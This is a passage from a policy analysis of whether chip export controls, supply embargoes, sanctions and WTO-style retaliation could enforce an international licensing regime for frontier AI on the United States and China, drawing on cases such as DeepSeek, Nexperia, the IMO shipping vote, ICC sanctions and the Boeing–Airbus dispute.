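100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is more than twice the threshold at which California's law treats a model as frontier AI, and over 200 times the limit in the MIRI draft. The cluster would use about 11 per cent of Huawei's 2026 production. The assumed efficiency may be too high, since Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and it is difficult to make tens of thousands of weaker chips work together. Even at half that efficiency, the run would still finish in six months.

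Chip controls can therefore limit how many such projects China runs, how often its developers can try again after a mistake, and how many people can use the result. They are unlikely to prevent a single project that the government has made its top priority, which is the kind of project for which it would defy an international regime.

Rented computers are easier to deny a company, because their owner can switch them off. The Commerce Department's new rule on overseas data centres, in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips going to any that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power, which works out at about 760 H200s. A customer can't easily get round it by renting from many sites, because training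 a frontier model requires closely connected chips and the rule counts linked data centres together. The rule also requires licences for shipments to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because the chips might go on to China. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, which is long enough to finish the training run in the calculation above.

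### What American developers need from abroad

The United States would begin with far more chips than China, but it doesn't make most of them. Nvidia and other American designers depend chiefly on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, made about four fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory in mid-2025. An alliance of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could, on paper, cut off these supplies to the American AI industry, as Washington cut off ZTE's supply of American parts.

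The table gives rough estimates of how long each loss would take to be felt, assuming a complete cut-off with no warning.

| What others could withhold | Who would have to act | Delay before a shortage | Main substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lithography machines | The Netherlands | One to three years | None for the finest circuits |
| Finished AI chips | Taiwan | Weeks to a few months | TSMC's Arizona plants, Intel, Samsung in Texas |
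| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Weeks to a few months | Micron, an American company |
| Foreign customers | Europe, India, Japan and others | None | Home sales, investors, government contracts |
| Foreign data-centre sites | The host country | None for sites in use | Sites in the United States |

Lithography would probably be the most powerful of these over ten years, but a Dutch ban on sales to the United States would mainly delay American factories that were not yet equipped. To reduce Nvidia's supply from Taiwan, the Netherlands would have to stop selling to TSMC, which had broken no rule and could keep using the machines it already had. Stopping spare parts and maintenance would work faster, perhaps within months. ASML could not act entirely independently of the United States, because the light sources in its machines come from a subsidiary in San Diego.

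Taiwan could cause a shortage sooner. An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory and further weeks in packaging and testing, so an embargo at the border would stop many chips that were nearly finished. TSMC began mass production in Arizona in late 2024, about four and a half years after announcing its first plant there. In October 2025 it made its first Arizona wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but the wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The American plants would reduce the effect of an embargo and could expand while it lasted, but they would probably need several years to replace what Taiwan makes. Micron, which had about a fifth of the memory market in mid-2025, is in a similar position. It could favour American buyers at once but could not quintuple its output in a year.

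These delays would do real harm to an American champion's plans. Its competitors would catch up while it waited for chips, and it might lack the capacity to run services it had promised customers. An embargo would do less harm to a project already under way, because a large American developer would keep the machines it already has. One per cent of the computing power that Nvidia ships in 2026 equals 230,000 H100s, which, on the same assumptions as before, would perform more than 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

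Shutting a company out of foreign markets seems a more promising penalty, because the company couldn't quickly replace the lost sales. Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, earn about half their revenue outside the United States, and Anthropic reported in 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude came from abroad. The import bans that Trager and colleagues propose would reach further. But a company can still finish a training run on its cash, on loans or with help from a government that wants the model, and it might hope that customers will find the finished model too useful to refuse. Smaller developers that spend more than they earn would be in greater danger, because investors might withdraw as soon as a ban looked likely.

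Few American developers need foreign data centres for a particular training run. The United States hosts most of the world's AI computing power, and companies go abroad largely for electricity, money and permission to build quickly. Losing a site in the Gulf would matter a great deal to a developer only if its newest cluster were there.

The suppliers would also have to act together. If South Korea stopped selling memory while Taiwan kept making processors, Micron would sell everything it could produce and Nvidia would offer the Koreans a higher price. All three countries depend on the United States for help with their defence. Miller found that dependence useful to Washington, and it would make the United States harder to punish. Even if the suppliers had no reason to fear American retaliation, American developers could keep using the chips they already own for months or years.

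### Whether the loss comes before the model is finished

Suppose a developer needs *m* more months to complete a forbidden project. Other countries take *a* months to establish the violation and agree on a penalty, and the developer can carry on for *s* months after they impose it. The penalty interrupts the project only if

*a* + *s* < *m*.

The developer has six months of work left and reaching agreement takes two of them, so the penalties can stop it only if it runs out of something it needs within the remaining four. Chips that are already installed last much longer than that. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty processors and memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. Even if each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost little more than 1 per cent of its chips, so a ban on replacements would barely have slowed it down.

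A supply ban can still work if the developer has started the project before acquiring all its hardware. If it has only half of the planned chips, work that would have taken six more months would take twelve, giving other governments six extra months to tighten the penalty or reach a settlement. Governments could improve their chances by monitoring chip orders and acting when a developer starts assembling an unusually large cluster, but the developer might not yet have broken any rule.

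Cutting off rented computers is much faster, because *s* can be close to zero if the contract allows it. Renting gives a future regime a penalty that selling doesn't, because the supplier can still cut off access. Washington may be slowing Chinese companies' work by excluding them from large rented clusters now, but it is also giving up a way to interrupt a forbidden project later. The companies will put more of their effort into chips that nobody outside China can switch off.

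The slower penalties would affect the models that come next. China would feel the loss of foreign memory chips or factory servicing most over the following year or two, and the United States would feel the loss of Taiwanese chips over about the same period. Either government might hesitate to begin a project that would set its whole industry back two years. It would have less reason to hesitate if it expected the finished model to secure its lead or speed up the search for substitutes. Once the project was nearly complete, stopping would help it little, because the penalty would already be coming and the model would be all it could still gain.

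## Whether fear of retaliation stops others from enforcing

Even if a penalty would hurt a superpower's champion, someone must be willing to impose it. In the sceptics' model, the retaliation enforcers expect, *r*, is large enough to protect a superpower. Several disputes since 2025 give some idea of how large *r* is in practice, but they are hard to interpret because a government that backs down seldom admits it was afraid and usually has other reasons too.

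### Moonshot and DeepSeek

In July 2026 American officials came close to punishing Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that had just released the model Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) described Kimi K3 as a match for the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, alleged that Moonshot had built it partly by distillation, training it on the answers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He also said that Moonshot had used Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, although American rules bar Chinese firms from buying them. Treasury Secretary Bessent warned that such companies could face financial sanctions or a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist.

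China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July. It accused Washington of "AI hegemonism", said the allegations had no factual or legal basis, and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that harmed Chinese interests, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). Moonshot credited the model's performance to its own design changes.

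Washington does not appear to have sanctioned or blacklisted Moonshot by 5 December. This looks like a retreat, and fear of China is one of several possible reasons. Distillation is a common technique, so officials would have had to show where ordinary use ended and theft began. Many American businesses like cheap Chinese models, and Nvidia's chief executive at the time argued for embracing Chinese AI instead of banning it, according to *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026). Trump was also preparing to receive Xi in September and may have avoided a quarrel because he wanted a deal. But part of what Washington wanted from China was a steady supply of rare earths, so it is hard to separate hope for a deal from fear of retaliation.

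The evidence is better for DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. In 2025 a committee of American agencies approved adding it, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. The administration then held off because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. Doubts about the evidence against the companies are a weaker explanation here, since the responsible officials had already found it sufficient. The public learned of the decision only in June 2026, through people familiar with the matter. Other retreats of this kind may never become public, so the known cases probably understate how often fear prevents enforcement.

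In November, Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia after the Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. But that rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they have copied anyone's model, so it is a poor substitute for a penalty tied to a violation.

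### The affiliates rule and rare earths

The US government had reason to take Chinese threats seriously after the autumn of 2025. On 30 September 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Entity List, published a rule extending the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Until then, a blacklisted company could often keep buying through a subsidiary.

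A licensing regime would need a similar rule, or a developer that lost its licence could move its engineers to a sister company and carry on. AI companies already use subsidiaries to get round other restrictions. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI and Google legally supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three companies on a Pentagon list of firms with likely military ties.

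China answered the affiliates rule on 9 October with its broadest rare-earth controls so far. They covered five more elements and, for the first time, goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the United States has long applied this kind of control to chips. Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. After he and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, both governments suspended their new measures for a year from 10 November, about six weeks after the American rule took effect. In November 2026 they extended the suspensions to 10 January 2027, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) record.

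China's retaliation evidently helped to remove an American enforcement measure. But China also withdrew the retaliation, so the tariff threat may equally have frightened Beijing. The bargain also covered soybeans, existing tariffs and port fees on Chinese ships, so it is hard to tell which concessions were made in return for which.

Both governments kept their older controls. Washington still withheld the best chips from China, and China still required licences for seven other rare earths, including two that manufacturers need for the magnets in missiles and electric cars. A new control may be easier to bargain away because fewer people have come to depend on it. If so, a revocation would also be easier to bargain away, because it would always be a new measure.

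China has since shown that it can also retaliate on a smaller scale. In June 2026, after Washington added companies to its list of Chinese military companies, Beijing banned exports of dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) to ten American firms, according to the state-run Global Times (*China adds 10 US entities to export control list*, 2026). Two of the ten, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are trying to build a rare-earth supply that does not depend on China.

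### Nexperia

The Netherlands had much less to threaten China with. On the day Washington published the affiliates rule, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, took the power to block major decisions at Nexperia, a company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars and other goods. He said he feared that its management was moving technology and production out of Europe. Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, was already on the Entity List. In a separate case, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive.

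China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which finish about 70 per cent of its products. Honda soon cut production in North America, and European carmakers warned that they might have to stop their assembly lines. After the Trump–Xi meeting, China began to exempt some civilian shipments. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order, calling the suspension a gesture of goodwill.

The order had lasted seven weeks. Karremans could reasonably say that it was no longer needed, since his legal ground for it was to protect the supply of chips and supplies were resuming. But China had interrupted those supplies in response to the order. He could also give way more easily because the court's suspension of the chief executive remained in force. Although the threat to car production changed the minister's decision, it did not change the court's, and in February 2026 the judges upheld the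 suspension and ordered an investigation of the company.

The carmakers had done nothing wrong, and most of them had no say in the matter. Retaliation against an AI penalty could also hurt companies that had no part in the decision. If the Netherlands or South Korea stopped supplying a champion, their own manufacturers might be the first to complain.

### The shipping vote

In 2025 the United States threatened a large group of countries at once. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, had drawn up a net-zero framework that would charge ships for emissions above set limits, at $100 a tonne for missing the stricter target and $380 a tonne for missing the more lenient one. Members approved the plan in April by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions, according to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*. They were due to adopt it formally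 in October.

Washington warned in April that it might take "reciprocal measures" and repeated the warning in August, according to *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*, a summary from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. Shakil and Baertlein (2025) reported that in October it was considering closing American ports to ships registered in countries that supported the framework, restricting visas, charging fees and imposing sanctions on officials.

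On 17 October the members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision for a year. China, India and Kenya, which had approved the framework in April, supported the delay, while Greece, Cyprus and Japan abstained. At least 14 of the 63 countries that had voted for the framework therefore did not vote against the delay. The motion would have failed if five of its supporters had voted against it instead.

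Many delegates blamed the United States. A Finnish representative told Dialogue Earth that US lobbying had focused on small island states and countries with large shipping registers. But delegates from Dominica and Papua New Guinea had their own worries about the price of imports, and researchers at University College London estimated that the rules could raise transport costs by about 5 per cent in 2028 and at least 20 per cent by 2035.

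Some supporters may also have preferred a delay to a defeat. Adoption required a two-thirds majority, and The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that countries with more than half the world's registered tonnage could then have overturned it. Fear is an especially weak explanation for China's vote, since China was openly defying Washington over rare earths that month.

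The framework came through talks in September 2026 largely intact despite American pressure, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026). Most countries, including China, still supported it when the members met again in December, but that meeting ended on the 4th without a decision. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) puts the earliest start for a carbon price at 2029, with more talks next April. Negotiators will now work from a weaker text. Under one of its options, a company that missed its target could invest in clean shipping projects and keep the returns instead of paying into a common fund, as Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains.

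The United States made its threats while it could still stop the framework by changing a few votes in London. Later, it would have had to deal with port inspectors all over the world. IMO conventions let member states inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain those that break the rules, so even the United States would have found the finished system hard to evade, according to an AFP report on TerraDaily. A ship that failed to comply could also have lost the certificate it needed for insurance and bank loans.

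### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States has never joined it, but the court claims jurisdiction over crimes that anyone commits on a member's territory. In 2020 the first Trump administration sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor over an investigation in Afghanistan that included American personnel. President Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021. That September a new prosecutor, Karim Khan, said he would concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State and give the allegations against Americans lower priority. He cited limited resources, which is a plausible reason when a superpower refuses to cooperate, but he also knew that a later president could restore the sanctions.

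The court has been firmer over Israel, an American ally. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, although members of Congress were threatening sanctions. In July 2025, after new sanctions had begun, the judges refused to withdraw the warrants. By October 2026 Washington had sanctioned 13 judges and prosecutors, including the court's president, Tomoko Akane. AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026) reports her August listing.

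On 9 October the United States sanctioned the court itself. The Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, promised to dismantle it "piece by piece", according to AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026). The measures take effect on 7 April 2027 and will punish companies and individuals that provide services to the court. Akane replied in a statement, *The ICC strongly rejects US sanctions against the institution*, that the court would continue its work.

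The court's 125 member states seem less determined than its judges. They met in The Hague from 30 November to discuss how to delay or soften the sanctions. Van den Berg (2026), in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, reports that diplomats expected no agreement on reforms, but several said privately that the members could "clarify" the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member countries. This would probably narrow that power. Anderson (2026), in *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up*, notes that some states have recently left the court. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced their departures together in 2025 and accused the court of neo-colonialism, so fear of Washington does not explain all the departures.

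The United States could put the same pressure on an AI licensing body without being a member. The body would need banking services, software and a great deal of computing power, and American companies supply much of each. China has fewer such services to withdraw, but it could still threaten the members' trade.

### The minimum-tax exemption

The global minimum tax is a harder case for people who trust automatic penalties. In 2021, about 140 countries and territories agreed to tax large multinational companies at 15 per cent or more. If a company's home country taxed it below that rate and did not collect the difference, other countries where it operated could. No one had to declare a violation or vote on a penalty, and a country could not protect its companies by staying out of the agreement.

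In January 2025 Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill whose Section 899 would have raised taxes on companies and investors from countries applying such rules to American firms. In late June the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American-owned multinationals from the parts that let foreign governments collect the difference, and Congress dropped Section 899. The wider group of countries behind the tax wrote the exemption into the rules in January 2026.

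The enforcers clearly backed down here, since both sides presented the exemption and the removal of Section 899 as parts of one bargain. Despite the exemption, each country can still charge the 15 per cent minimum on profits that American companies earn within its borders. The United States also had its own minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits, which gave the other governments a respectable reason to treat the two systems as equivalent.

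### Measures that survived a threat

Other governments have gone ahead despite retaliation or the threat of it. The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for favouring its own advertising technology, less than two weeks after Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. The Commission had reportedly delayed the fine for a few days because its trade commissioner feared it would endanger a tariff agreement with Washington. Canada, by contrast, cancelled its tax on digital services in June, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it and just before the first payments were due. Canada sells about three quarters of its exports to the United States, compared with about a fifth for the European Union.

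The United States took a greater risk in November 2026. It tightened its chip restrictions on the Monday before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, as AsiaOne reported, with the rare-earth truce due to expire in less than two months. China could have responded by restoring its October controls, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A Chinese trade researcher called this a sign of goodwill. The extension lasts only until 27 January, when Beijing will have another chance to use the ban.

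The chip restrictions show that a superpower will risk retaliation for something it values highly, in this case its lead in AI. They are weaker evidence of whether it would take the same risk to carry out an international body's decision. Washington still finds some targets easier to restrict than others. On 23 November it filed a rule adding Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List over the risk that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule does not allege that any diversion took place. But DeepSeek was still not on the list in June, although the committee had approved its listing the year before.

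### What made enforcers hold firm

| Measure | Enforcer | Further decision needed to apply it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's listing | United States | Yes, by the administration | Held back, at least until June 2026 |
| Affiliates rule | United States | No | Suspended, along with China's reply |
| Nexperia order | Netherlands | Yes, by a minister | Suspended, though the court's measures stayed |
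| Shipping charge | IMO members | Yes, a vote to adopt it | Delayed twice |
| Arrest warrants | International Criminal Court | Yes, by judges | Upheld in 2025 despite sanctions |
| Minimum tax | About 140 countries and territories | No | Changed to exempt American groups |
| Canadian digital tax | Canada | No | Cancelled |
| Google fine | European Union | Yes, by the Commission | Imposed |
| Overseas chip rule | United States | Yes, on licence applications | Kept |

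These disputes are well known, not randomly sampled, so the number of retreats is weak evidence of how often threats work. Comparing the disputes is more useful. The contrast between Canada and the European Union suggests that large enforcers did better than small ones. But size can't explain the difference between the DeepSeek and chip cases, because the United States was the enforcer in both. It probably cared much more about keeping China short of computing power than about adding one more name to a list. A licensing regime would therefore need large members that believe the rules make them safer, because they are unlikely to risk a trade war just to support the organisation.

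Countries that enforce a rule together spread the harm from retaliation, but a superpower can choose which of them to punish. Suppose 50 countries each gain 5 from enforcing a rule, and a superpower can inflict total harm of 100. If it punishes them equally, each loses 2 and still has reason to enforce. But if the rule fails once ten countries drop out, the superpower can direct all the harm at ten of them. Each of the ten then expects to lose 10 for a gain of 5, and backs down. American lobbying at the International Maritime Organization seems to have worked this way.

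The other 40 countries could prevent this by paying 1.5 each into a fund, enough to give every threatened country 6. Each threatened country would then gain 1 overall, and each paying country would still keep 3.5 of its gain. A related 2023 European Union law lets the whole Union respond with trade measures to economic pressure on one member. A licensing regime could similarly compensate members for retaliation, but its richest members would have to agree to pay before they knew how much.

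An automatic penalty takes effect even if a minister who fears retaliation does nothing. But governments can still respond to pressure by changing the rule, as the members of the minimum tax did. Requiring nearly every member's consent to soften a penalty could prevent this, but the United States and China would have to accept that requirement when the regime was founded, and either could refuse to join unless the others dropped it.

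Judges were harder to sway than ministers in both the Nexperia and ICC cases, probably because they didn't have to protect exports or answer to voters. A licensing body could let independent judges decide whether a violation occurred and let its members decide the penalty. Retaliation would then be less likely to prevent a finding, but members could still refuse to act on it.

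## Whether trade rulings have made the United States and China comply

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules for more than 160 members, has done more than any other international body to authorise penalties against superpowers. Its panels and arbitrators decide whether a country has broken the rules and how large the penalty may be, but the winning country must impose it. The United States has repealed several laws after losing cases, and China has rewritten many regulations, but examples of either giving up something it considered vital are harder to find.

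### From a complaint to a penalty

A case begins with talks between the two governments. If these fail, the complaining country can ask for a panel, usually of three trade specialists, to hear the dispute. Until 2019 the loser could appeal points of law to a standing court, the Appellate Body. The WTO's members then adopt the ruling unless every one of them, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed trade disputes before the WTO opened in 1995, all members had to agree to adopt a ruling. *A History of the Extraterritorial Income (ETI) and Foreign Sales Corporation (FSC)* (Brumbaugh, 2006) points out that this effectively gave each country a veto. The United States and China would have the same veto under the MIRI draft.

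The loser then gets a reasonable time to comply, normally no more than 15 months. If the two sides disagree about whether it has complied, another panel decides. If it has not, the winner may ask to suspend trade benefits it owes the loser, usually by raising tariffs. If the loser disputes the amount, arbitrators set an annual limit, normally equal to the trade the winner loses each year because of the violation. This is a narrow form of outcasting, since only the injured country may exclude the offender, and only up to a stated amount.

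Arbitrators set a limit in each of these disputes:

| Dispute | Complaint | Limit set | Annual limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export tax break | 1997 | 2002 | $4,043 million | Repealed after EU tariffs began |
| US cotton subsidies | 2002 | 2009 | $295 million at first | United States paid Brazil |
| US ban on online gambling | 2003 | 2007 | $21 million | No compliance |
| US meat labels | 2008 | 2015 | C$1,055 million (Canada), $228 million (Mexico) | Repealed before any tariffs |
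| European aid to Airbus | 2004 | 2019 | $7,497 million | Tariffs, then a truce |
| US aid to Boeing | 2004 | 2020 | $3,993 million | Tariffs, then a truce |

### Measures the United States gave up

The United States retreated fastest over steel. In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel for three years. The tariffs were a "safeguard", a temporary protection for an industry that imports are damaging. The EU and seven other WTO members, including China, complained, and the Appellate Body ruled against the United States on 10 November 2003. Safeguard rules let the winners retaliate almost at once, without waiting for an arbitrator. The EU had a list of about $2.2 billion of American goods ready, chosen partly to hurt states that mattered in the coming presidential election, such as Florida, which grows oranges. Bush lifted the tariffs on 4 December,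 before the EU could act. He said they had achieved their purpose, and American manufacturers that used steel had been complaining about its price, but the timing is hard to explain without the European threat.

Congress took much longer to give up a tax break for exporters, which benefited Boeing among others. According to *Tax Treatment for “Foreign Sales Corporations”*, a chronology from the Office of the US Trade Representative, the EU complained in November 1997 and won in February 2000. Congress replaced the tax break with a similar one that November, and the EU had to win again. Arbitrators then allowed it to put 100 per cent tariffs on up to $4,043 million of American goods a year. Brumbaugh records that the EU held off while Congress discussed repeal, and began to phase in tariffs in March 2004. Congress repealed the tax break that October. The repeal let some exporters keep benefits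 during a transition, so the EU brought and won another case, and Congress ended those benefits in May 2006.

Brumbaugh traces the dispute to 1971. A GATT panel ruled against an earlier version of the tax break in 1976, and the United States kept it until 1984 without conceding that it was illegal. The tariffs do seem to have pushed Congress to act, since it had done little about repeal in two years of discussion and then changed the law within eight months. But Congress softened the change with a new tax deduction for manufacturers in general, so many exporters lost less than the $4 billion figure suggests.

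The dispute over meat labels is the clearest success. American shops had to tell customers where cattle and pigs had been born, raised and slaughtered, which encouraged meat companies to avoid Canadian and Mexican animals. The United States lost in 2012 and issued a revised rule in 2013, which the Appellate Body also rejected in May 2015, according to the WTO's *US – COOL* (2021). On 7 December arbitrators set the limits on retaliation shown in the table. Canada had asked for about three times as much, according to Reuters' *Canada, Mexico win $1 billion sanctions against US. in meat spat* (2015). On 18 December President Obama signed a repeal for beef and pork, which Tidgren's *Congress Repeals Country of Origin Labeling Requirements* describes as a response to the award.

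The meat industry had fought the labels since the early 2000s, according to CBS News' *Where's that meat from?*, so the threat mainly helped people who already wanted repeal. Steel users were in the same position in 2003. A frontier AI developer's domestic rivals might welcome its punishment, but its customers and investors would not, and officials who believed the country's lead depended on the developer would side with its customers and investors.

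### Paying Brazil and disappointing Antigua

Brazil complained about American cotton subsidies in 2002 and won two years later. The United States dropped one subsidy and kept others. In 2009 arbitrators allowed Brazil $294.7 million a year in retaliation, about a ninth of what it had asked for, according to McGivern (2009), a trade lawyer at White & Case. Part of the award came from a formula based on American guarantees for foreign buyers' loans, which is presumably why the Carnegie Endowment gives a total of $830 million. Brazil could also suspend some protection for American intellectual property, although McGivern thought the arbitrators had tightly limited this.

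Brazil's threat to patents worried American drug and film companies, which had nothing to do with cotton. A day before Brazil's measures were to begin in April 2010, Washington agreed to pay $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers. It stopped paying in 2013 and settled the dispute in 2014. USTR's *United States and Brazil Reach Agreement to End WTO Cotton Dispute* (2014) lists the terms, which included a final $300 million for the fund and new rules for the loan guarantees. Brazil gave up its right to retaliate and, according to the Congressional Research Service, promised not to bring new cases against American cotton support while the 2014 farm law was in force.

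Good Authority's *Why the deal to pay Brazil $300 million* argues that the United States had bought permission to keep breaking the rules. Warren Schwartz and Alan Sykes's *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the World Trade Organization* (2002) is less critical of such arrangements. It compares the WTO system to contract law, which often lets a party break a contract if it pays for the loss. That may be a sensible way to settle a dispute over cotton, but the deal with Brazil did not include poorer cotton growers in Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali. If a superpower settled a case about a dangerous AI model by paying the country that complained, everyone else would still be exposed to the model.

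Antigua, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, got less from its case than Brazil did. It complained in 2003 that American law shut out its online casinos. In April 2005 the Appellate Body held that the United States had opened its market to gambling services, apparently without meaning to. It ruled that the United States could restrict these services to protect public morals, but not while it seemed to let American companies take online bets on horse races. Another panel found in March 2007 that the United States had still not complied.

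Antigua asked for $3.4 billion a year. The arbitrators allowed $21 million, and let Antigua collect it by suspending American copyrights and patents, since tariffs on American food and machinery would mainly have hurt Antiguans. WTO members gave final authorisation in January 2013. Antigua discussed a website that would sell American films and music without paying their owners, but never opened one. The United States, meanwhile, negotiated to withdraw its gambling commitment and offered larger partners, such as the EU and Japan, concessions in other services. The US Trade Representative's page on the case, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, still lists it as pending.

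Antigua won the right to retaliate, but its economy was too small to put much pressure on the United States. Under an AI regime, a small country harmed by an American model might likewise prove its case and receive permission to punish the developer, but have nothing to withhold that would matter to the developer.

### Whether China complies in substance or on paper

China joined the WTO in December 2001. Over the next two decades, no complainant imposed WTO-authorised tariffs on it, largely because China usually changed a rule after losing a case over it. It removed a charge on imported car parts in 2009, after losing to the EU, the United States and Canada. In August 2014 the Appellate Body ruled against China's limits on rare earth exports, and China ended its quotas in January 2015 and its export taxes that May.

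In 2025, however, China restricted rare earth exports again, this time through licences. It had defended the old quotas as conservation but justified the licences on national security grounds, which are much harder to challenge at the WTO.

Payment cards are a better test of what China does for a national champion. UnionPay, which banks founded in 2002 with the central bank's approval, had a near-monopoly on processing card payments in Chinese currency. A panel ruled against parts of this arrangement in July 2012. China said it had complied by the agreed deadline a year later, but the United States disagreed. Foreign companies still needed licences, and China was slow to issue the rules for getting them. American Express received a licence in 2020, eight years after the ruling, and Mastercard's joint venture received one in 2023, by which time most Chinese customers were paying by phone.

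Timothy Webster calls this sort of result "paper compliance" in his 2014 article of that name, though he also finds that China usually carries out rulings. James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu are more favourable in *Disciplining China's Trade Practices at the WTO* (2018), finding that China took some step towards opening its market in all but one of the completed cases. They want other countries to bring more cases. The US Trade Representative has told Congress that the United States won every case against China that reached a decision, but that the policies behind the disputes survived.

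These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Bacchus and his colleagues count changes to the measures in dispute, while the Trade Representative asks whether China's industrial policy changed. Complainants also tend to choose cases about published rules, because they can prove them. Beijing could likewise formally cancel an AI developer's licence while its engineers continued their work at a sister company.

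China has won cases against the United States too. In 2019 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by $3,579 million a year over the way Washington calculated duties on underpriced imports, and in 2022 by $645 million over duties on subsidised imports. China does not appear to have used either right. By 2019 the two countries had already put tariffs on most of each other's goods, so permission to add more was of little use.

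### Boeing and Airbus

Airbus and Boeing make most of the world's large airliners, and both have had government help for decades. In 2004 the United States complained mainly about launch aid, cheap loans from France, Germany, Spain and Britain that Airbus repaid only as it sold the aircraft. The EU complained about research money from NASA and the Pentagon and about tax breaks, including those from Washington State, where Boeing has its largest factories. The Appellate Body found that both sides had given unlawful subsidies, and later found that neither had removed all of them.

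The United States was the first to win the right to retaliate. The WTO set the limit at about $7.5 billion a year, according to the notice reproduced in Scoop's *Arbitrator issues decision in Airbus subsidy dispute*, and members authorised the measures on 14 October 2019, according to Baker McKenzie. Within days the United States imposed tariffs of 10 per cent on European aircraft and 25 per cent on goods such as cheese, wine and single malt whisky. A year later the WTO arbitrators set the EU's limit at about $4 billion, and the EU put tariffs on American aircraft, tobacco and spirits.

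These sums capped the value of the goods that Washington and Brussels could tax, so the tariffs themselves were smaller. Even at 25 per cent on all the goods covered, the American tariffs would have raised less than $1.9 billion a year, compared with Airbus's 2019 revenue of about €70 billion. Much of the burden also fell on people outside the aircraft industry.

The pressure had some effect. In early 2020 Washington State repealed its main tax break, with Boeing's support, and that summer Airbus agreed to pay more interest on its French and Spanish loans for the A350. But the A350 had been carrying passengers since 2015, so the governments already had what they wanted from the loans, and a higher interest rate could not undo that.

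In March 2021 the United States and the European Union suspended their tariffs in the Boeing-Airbus dispute, and in June they extended the suspension for five years. The terms published by USTR committed them to jointly address the "non-market practices" of other countries, by which they meant China's support for its own aircraft industry. In *Statement by President Joseph R. Biden, Jr. on Agreement with the European Union on Boeing-Airbus*, Biden (2021) discussed this cooperation almost as much as the truce. The two sides referred the question of past subsidies to a working group. William Reinsch, a former American trade official, told the Associated Press that they had "kind of kicked the can down the road" (HeraldNet, *EU, US reach deal to end Airbus-Boeing trade dispute*).

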